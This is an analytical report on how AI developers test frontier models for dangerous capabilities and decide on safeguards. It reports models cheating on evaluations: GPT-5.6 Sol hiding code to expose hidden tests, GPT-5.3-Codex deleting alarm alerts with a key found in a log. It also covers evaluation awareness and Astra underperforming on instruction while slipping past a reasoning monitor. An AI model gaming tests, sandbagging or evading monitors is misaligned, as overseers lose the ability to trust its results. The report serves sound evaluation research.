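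The trial would establish that the models help enough to matter only if the whole interval were above the level that matters, and would rule this out only if the whole interval were below it. Company thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful help" without giving a number. If the phrase meant tripling a novice's chance at a typical task, the trial would be good evidence that these models did not reach the threshold. If it meant a 25% increase, the trial would be inconclusive, because the interval extends well to both sides of 1.25.

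The trial is also out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August 2025. They also may not have made full use of the models. Two-fifths of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells might have helped. The researchers therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real novice working alone would probably do worse.

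A company might falsely clear the models if it treated the trial's non-significant difference as proof of no effect. It might also raise a false alarm if it looked only at the models' scores on written tests.

The trial also shows that choosing a proxy is difficult. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes bottleneck assessments, which test a skill that experts think attackers lack, from threat simulations, which rehearse a large part of the attack. Novices found growing cells much easier than Hong and colleagues had expected, and assembling DNA and producing the virus much harder. A bottleneck assessment based on the original expectations might therefore have tested the wrong skill. A simulation avoids this problem, but differences between the groups are measurable only if enough participants succeed.

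### Tests with faulty answer keys

Thresholds for AI research depend partly on programming tests, and OpenAI has audited two of the best-known. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company adapted a set of programming problems in 2024 for its Preparedness Framework. Each problem comes from a real software project. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Engineers screened the problems and kept 500.

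OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the screening had missed many flaws. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name failed. Others checked for features that the description did not specify.

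That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If the flaws made all 82 impossible, a model that solved every sound problem would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The apparent slowdown in progress may therefore have been mostly a limit of the test. Flaws like these make a model look weaker than it is and can cause a false clearance.

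OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction, one that inflated scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the published fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so the models had probably seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

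The audit cannot show which error was larger overall, because OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed. Tests that accept wrong answers would mostly belong to the 362 problems OpenAI left out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the faults make a task unfairly hard, but some tests are so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks according to engineers, and in 4.1% according to an automated review.

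The best models had nevertheless reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the set. Some of these passes may reflect real skill at guessing what the tests required, but others may reflect copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

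### How to score a model that cheats

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR scored tasks the model completed by cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

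| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

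A developer with a 40-hour threshold could clear the model under the first method but find that it had reached the threshold under the other two. The right method depends on the danger being tested for. A stolen answer doesn't show whether the model can do the engineering work, so counting it as a success could cause a false alarm, and counting it as a failure could cause a false clearance. For a cyberattack threshold, though, breaking into hidden files is itself some evidence of the ability being tested.

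METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but it means the conclusion depended little on the time-horizon test and partly on the developer's data. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

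Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks, even with the low token cap. The set had no harder tasks, so AISI could not tell where the models' reliability would start to fall.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because testers are watching, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. When testers compare its behaviour with a safety floor, such good behaviour causes a false clearance and such bad behaviour a false alarm. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the main worry is that a model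 will deliberately underperform, which could also lead to a false clearance.

Whether models notice tests is a separate question from whether noticing changes their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines both in eight experiments on 37 openly available models, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use, though a model could do this without acting on the distinction.

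Even so, one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

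If a model is hiding an ability, testers can sometimes draw it out by training the model further on examples of good performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires having such examples. Testers have them for known kinds of software flaw, but not for attacks that no human has discovered.

### Whether tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because failing a test does not prove that the model lacks the ability. AISI's experiments support this, since many models were still improving when they reached the cap.

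If every score were a lower bound, however, every error would make the model look weaker. Several of the measured errors do the opposite.

| Error | Apparent ability | Likely mistake at a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low token cap, poor tools or too little training | Too low | False clearance |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Too low | False clearance |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | False clearance |
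| Lax tests, memorised or copied answers | Too high | False alarm |
| Feedback that an attacker would not have | Too high | False alarm |
| Written questions in place of practical work | Often too high | False alarm |
| Too few tasks or participants | Either | Either |

The lower-bound argument therefore holds for individual successes, provided they are genuine. It does not hold for a total score that includes copied answers, or for the amount of harm a model makes possible. For example, high scores on biology questions did not guarantee that novices using the models would do much better in the laboratory.

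When a model has tested below its threshold, errors that lower scores matter more than errors that inflate them, because only errors that lower scores can cause a false clearance on their own. A developer that wants to clear a model should therefore look for these errors first. A developer that wants to know whether an alarm is real should look for leaked answers and test the ability in practice.

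### What would make a "ruled out" verdict credible

Testers can't prove that no method will ever draw out an ability, but they can estimate how unlikely it is that they missed it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which testers try many prompts and get no harmful answers. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers at a rate *d* and an acceptable one at a lower rate *a*, a clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

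((1 − *d*) / (1 − *a*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the odds fall about 14-fold, which is strong evidence. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, they fall by less than a quarter. At those lower rates, testers would need about 4,600 prompts to reduce the odds tenfold. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

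A more skilled search provides more evidence per attempt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team can elicit the harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the probability of danger was 50% before the test, it is now 10%, which is still above the 4.8% that justified safeguards in the hacking example. A second, independent failure lowers it to about 1.2%.

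To use this calculation, testers have to know how often their methods find the ability in a model that has it. They could estimate this with a positive control, much as a hospital checks a diagnostic test on patients known to have the disease. One team would train a model to have a dangerous ability and conceal it, and another would try to find it using the normal tests. If the second team usually failed, finding nothing in a new model would be very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

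Repeated tests also have to be independent. Kaur notes that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, there is a limit to how much evidence any combination of those tests can provide. A hundred clean results might then provide little more evidence than one.

Testers should also keep adding effort until it stops improving results. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger token cap still lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on time or turns can also make performance level off, so a plateau is not conclusive. Reading the failed attempts helps show whether the model lacked the ability, ran out of time or met a faulty test.

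For models behind the frontier, the Frontier Model Forum describes a method that takes less work, called relative assessment. A developer compares a new model with an older one that it considered safe without special safeguards. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant tests, it probably doesn't need those safeguards either. But any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one, and the method doesn't work for a developer's most capable model, which has no stronger predecessor.

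A verdict also applies only to users whose efforts the testers could match. Barnett and Thiergart argue that being better than human attackers at drawing out a model's abilities is not enough to clear a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no person knows how to draw out. So the same test results could justify concluding that a model wouldn't help novices, but leave open what it could do unsupervised.

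## Release decisions when a capability could not be ruled out

Companies usually have to decide how to release a model before anyone has settled how far to trust its test results. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to several borderline results with precautionary designations, treating a model as dangerous because they could not show otherwise. Their reports give the scores and the reasoning, which for some models can now be compared with later evidence.

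### Claude Opus 4 and a trial in planning an attack

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, than any earlier Anthropic model had, although it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

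Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded how well the plans handled the key steps. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said Opus 4 had led to "significantly greater" performance than Google search or earlier models.

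The size of this benefit is uncertain because each group had only nine people, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about plus or minus one standard deviation of individual scores. An attacker also needs more than a good plan. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, was too small to show how much such help matters in practical work.

Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that the company had not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Once Anthropic could no longer rule the capability out, the policy arguably left it little choice but to apply them, although it called the decision proactive. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company describing the measures as "precautionary and provisional".

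*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had the safeguards ready because it began implementing them for future models, when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Classifiers checked what users sent and received in real time and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including early limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. These limits should give staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic reported that the safeguards required "moderate" extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions.

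Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It later repeated its reason for the decision, that it could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with a basic scientific education. In February 2026, the company's biology tests were still inconclusive.

### ChatGPT agent and small steps that add up

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as having High capability in biology, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

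The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology laboratories, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, all of which had beaten the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%).

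SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, found a clearer difference. It chose ten questions that required searching the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio's other results were less reliable because the agent apparently changed during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing a long search. It scored below o3 on two tests.

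OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could considerably help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. The model also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

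OpenAI explained the designation by saying that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each improvement looked minor, but several together could carry a model over the threshold. Yet OpenAI had still placed o3 below High in June, as BGR reported. If these results were too weak to rule out High capability in the agent in July, the case for ruling it out in o3 a month earlier cannot have been much stronger. The agent was better at combining sources, but the scores alone don't show whether that changed the designation or whether OpenAI's safeguards had become ready.

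On the day of the launch, OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote on X that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

A monitor checked all the agent's traffic. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous content. It expected an attacker to need help repeatedly over weeks or months, which would give the monitor many chances to catch them. If the monitor missed 16% of dangerous requests independently, an attacker would get ten in a row past it about once in 90 million attempts. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because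 a trick that fools the monitor once may work every time.

More than a year later, the designation was still precautionary. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5 in August 2025 in almost the same words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, and says that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. It refused about 16 others, which OpenAI counted as correct, raising the score to 90%. Counting refusals as correct prevents safety training from hiding an ability, but it assumes that Astra knew every answer it withheld. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and one other because models may have reached the highest scores the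 tests can usefully measure.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and three warning tests

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, all of which required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It matched each skill with a benchmark and set a "canary threshold" for it. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all.

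OpenAI considered high scores on all three benchmarks necessary for High capability but not sufficient, partly because none of the benchmarks included active defenders. A model that fails any one of them can therefore be cleared. OpenAI chose to treat a model that passes all three as High, although it is still a borderline case.

The clearest improvement was in simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. In one scenario, the model had triggered too many alarms, so it found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model failed the scenario.

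The two models scored about the same on the other benchmarks. They did equally well on professional hacking exercises. On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. That is less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 4.5 points even if every attempt was independent. OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked consistency. If that decision was based on the CVE-Bench score, it could easily have gone the other way by chance.

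Irregular's tests also showed little sign of a jump in capability. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at network attacks and 72% of its attempts to find and exploit flaws. GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 100% and 80%, though it ran with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, tracked suspicious activity by account, and required frequent users of its riskier abilities to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also redirected high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. A security researcher whose requests were redirected would have received weaker help.

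Later models made the precaution look well timed. OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. By September, at least one success had been recorded on six of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges for GPT-5.6 Sol and on nine for Astra. If the challenges stayed comparable, models went from solving none to nearly all in seven months. OpenAI therefore had several months to improve its safeguards before much stronger models arrived, though the later results don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level in February.

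### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI began deciding on Astra's release before the model was ready. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

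OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The earlier precautions had mainly concerned what customers could do with a model, but these also covered what Astra might do by itself inside the company.

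On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

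OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also developed a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours.

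Irregular's results were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts describe two. OpenAI no longer called the designation precautionary, but it still had to judge how many successes were enough and how well defended a target had to be.

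OpenAI reports that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to open it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, after which it paused some training for two weeks. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

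### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an alert without a designation

Google DeepMind responded to a similar warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro by preparing safeguards, but it did not treat the model as having reached the critical level. The model, which Google released as a preview in March 2025, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. To reach the critical level, a model would have to provide help that cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The company thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach that level, as quoted by Newman and colleagues.

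Google's own assessments found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both below the critical level, so its models were taking longer to reach that level than the company had feared. Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of the company's first set of hard hacking challenges but none of the harder second set. The second set may measure the critical level better, but a company can always keep a model below a threshold by requiring it to pass harder tests.

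GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached warning thresholds that their developers had set below the full capability. OpenAI treated this as enough to require the safeguards for a model with the capability, while Google DeepMind did more testing and sped up its work on safeguards. Google DeepMind took the greater risk if OpenAI was right that such results cannot rule a capability out, but it avoided restricting a model unnecessarily if its own later assessments are correct.

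### Borderline results that ended in clearance

Several models came close to a threshold shortly before a successor received a precautionary designation. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 but acknowledged that models in the near future might. OpenAI called both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" in cybersecurity but judged that neither had reached High. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the scores alongside other evidence before clearing earlier models. The small differences between some successive models suggest that judgement mattered as much as the scores, although steady progress would also produce near misses followed by designations if every verdict were correct.

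Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the clearest case of a company resolving its own doubt about a model's capabilities. Three months after the release, Google DeepMind decided that the model was below the weapons threshold.

#### Experts who set the cut-offs

Astra also had to clear the Critical level in biology, which concerns highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI has no record of a model enabling an expert to design such a threat, so it cannot use past cases to determine which score would be worrying. It held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the cut-offs for three new tests. For a fourth test, on the viral shells used in gene therapy, it relied on guidance from internal and external experts.

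| What the model had to predict | Cut-off | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells package (correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

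Astra fell short of all four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need Critical safeguards for biology. Astra came closest on viral shells, where its score was about three-quarters of the way from that of a freely available model of protein sequences (0.288) to the cut-off. If the experts had recommended a cut-off of 0.5, Astra would have exceeded it. OpenAI acknowledges that the other three cut-offs were difficult to set and expects to revise its thresholds. Publishing the range of the experts' answers would show how easily another panel could have reached a different conclusion.

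OpenAI had begun replacing two older tests before it tested Astra, so it is less likely to have chosen the new ones to suit the result. A survey of 20 experts had informed the older cut-offs, including one of 30% on a test of which proteins bind to a target. Astra scored zero on that test, but some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software variable that each question had only one right answer, a flaw that expert advice on the cut-off could not fix.

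Any low score could also reflect deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to answer questions badly and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one test, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to detect such behaviour reliably. This makes Astra's low scores on the biology tests weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, although the experiment does not show that it underperformed on them.

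Anthropic also relied on judgement, more than it would have liked, when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6 on AI research in February 2026.

### The decisions compared

| Model | Threshold | Main evidence | Decision | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons, ASL-3 | Much better attack plans in a small trial | Full safeguards as a precaution | Still unresolved; laboratory trial inconclusive |
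| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology, High | Mostly similar to o3; 4 of 10 against 1.5 on literature searches | Full safeguards as a precaution | Successors still High only as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Weapons, critical level | Enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold | Extra safeguards during further study | Below the critical level after three months |
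| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber, High | 12 of 15 network scenarios; none of Irregular's long attacks | Full safeguards as a precaution | Much stronger successors within seven months |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cyber, Critical | Working attacks on a browser and a kernel | Internal work paused, then stronger safeguards | OpenAI confirmed the designation after 25 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Cyber, critical level | Reached the alert threshold | Faster preparation, no designation | Successors still below the critical level |
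| GPT-5.2-Codex, before February 2026 | Cyber, High | 8 of 15 network scenarios; 87% on CVE-Bench | Cleared | Successor treated as High |

#### Whether the precautions were justified

Astra is the only model here that its developer later found to have the capability. Deep Think turned out not to have it, and the other three precautionary designations remain unresolved. A precautionary policy could still be correct even if most of its precautions were false alarms. If a false clearance is 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the probability that a model has the capability is above about 5%.

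Whether developers acted at the right probability matters more, but none of these reports gives a probability. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex and Critical for Astra, which could mean a 5% or a 60% chance. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the companies apply the same standard to each model, or a stricter one when safeguards are already available.

Companies also tend to keep precautions once they have adopted them. In September 2026 OpenAI treated its smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and reused the safeguards it had built for their predecessors. This saves effort and protects against clearing a model by mistake. But a company that already has the safeguards has less reason to fund a large laboratory trial that might show they are unnecessary.

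#### What they cost

The reported drawbacks of the safeguards were modest for the earlier models, mainly extra computing and some blocked requests, but larger for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring alone. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

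Astra's normal safeguards also hinder defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with these safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. A security team outside the Daybreak Blue programme therefore loses most of the model's help with this kind of work. The arrangement protects the public without unreasonably hindering defenders only if qualified defenders can join quickly.

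Astra's safeguards affected biology users less. SecureBio found that they refused 83% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in a thousand were dangerous, the safeguards would refuse about 57 harmless requests for every dangerous one they refused. The true number could be lower if SecureBio's harmless examples resembled dangerous requests more than ordinary questions do.

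#### What the published record leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from developers writing about their own models. They also decide which outside results to include. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the internal report on its safeguards because the full version could help attackers. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but because of it, readers usually learn of a borderline result only if the company considered it borderline.

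Trials measuring how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks are the most informative type of study, but they were also rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for such trials and listed one for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. A developer that never runs one will have fewer borderline results to report, and could appear safer than a developer that does.

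Results can be hard to compare even when a test is repeated. OpenAI gave the human baseline for its 350 virology questions as 40% in July 2025 and 22.1% in February 2026, a difference that may reflect a change in scoring. Outsiders could find out whether a precaution was necessary only if developers ran old and new models on the same version of a test and published both results, including for models they had cleared.

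## A threshold declared met on expected progress

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had reached its threshold for AI research. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. Outsiders can examine the declaration more closely than most release decisions because METR had just spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company's models were improving.

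### What counts as a doubling

Extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI research, according to a METR assessment republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic's threshold is meant to catch this speed-up. The threshold is met if the company sees the pace of progress double or expects it to, or if it builds a model that could replace all of its researchers.

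According to Zinner, Anthropic tests for a doubling by comparing the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such contributions. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that the acceleration will grow if the trend continues.

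Testers can compare one model's score on a set of hacking tasks with a fixed level. To measure how quickly a company's models are improving, they need scores from a series of models, the dates of those models, and an estimate of how fast progress would otherwise have been.

### Why faster researchers may not double the pace

Researchers' productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

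This is partly because researchers have to wait for computers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a researcher who used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and who now tries far more. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may find nothing useful.

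A simple economic model shows how the two figures could fit together. Suppose that computing power is fixed and that the pace of progress is proportional to

(research labour)<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *a* is less than 1 because extra labour helps less when computing power is scarce. If 12 times the labour produces twice the pace, *a* is about 0.28. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only about 21%.

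The figure of 12 is very uncertain. It came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, that claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Writing code four times as fast does not necessarily make an employee four times as productive overall.

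Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumed the code was as good and concise as before. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, a gain slightly above twofold would speed up progress by only about a fifth under the formula above.

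### The August report and its private version

In May, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, where the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, and had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. The reviewers accepted the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but considered the report's own evidence inadequate. They recommended a larger survey and indicators that would give earlier warning.

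The next report came out on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

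Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

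The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how easily it could have been wrong.

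METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

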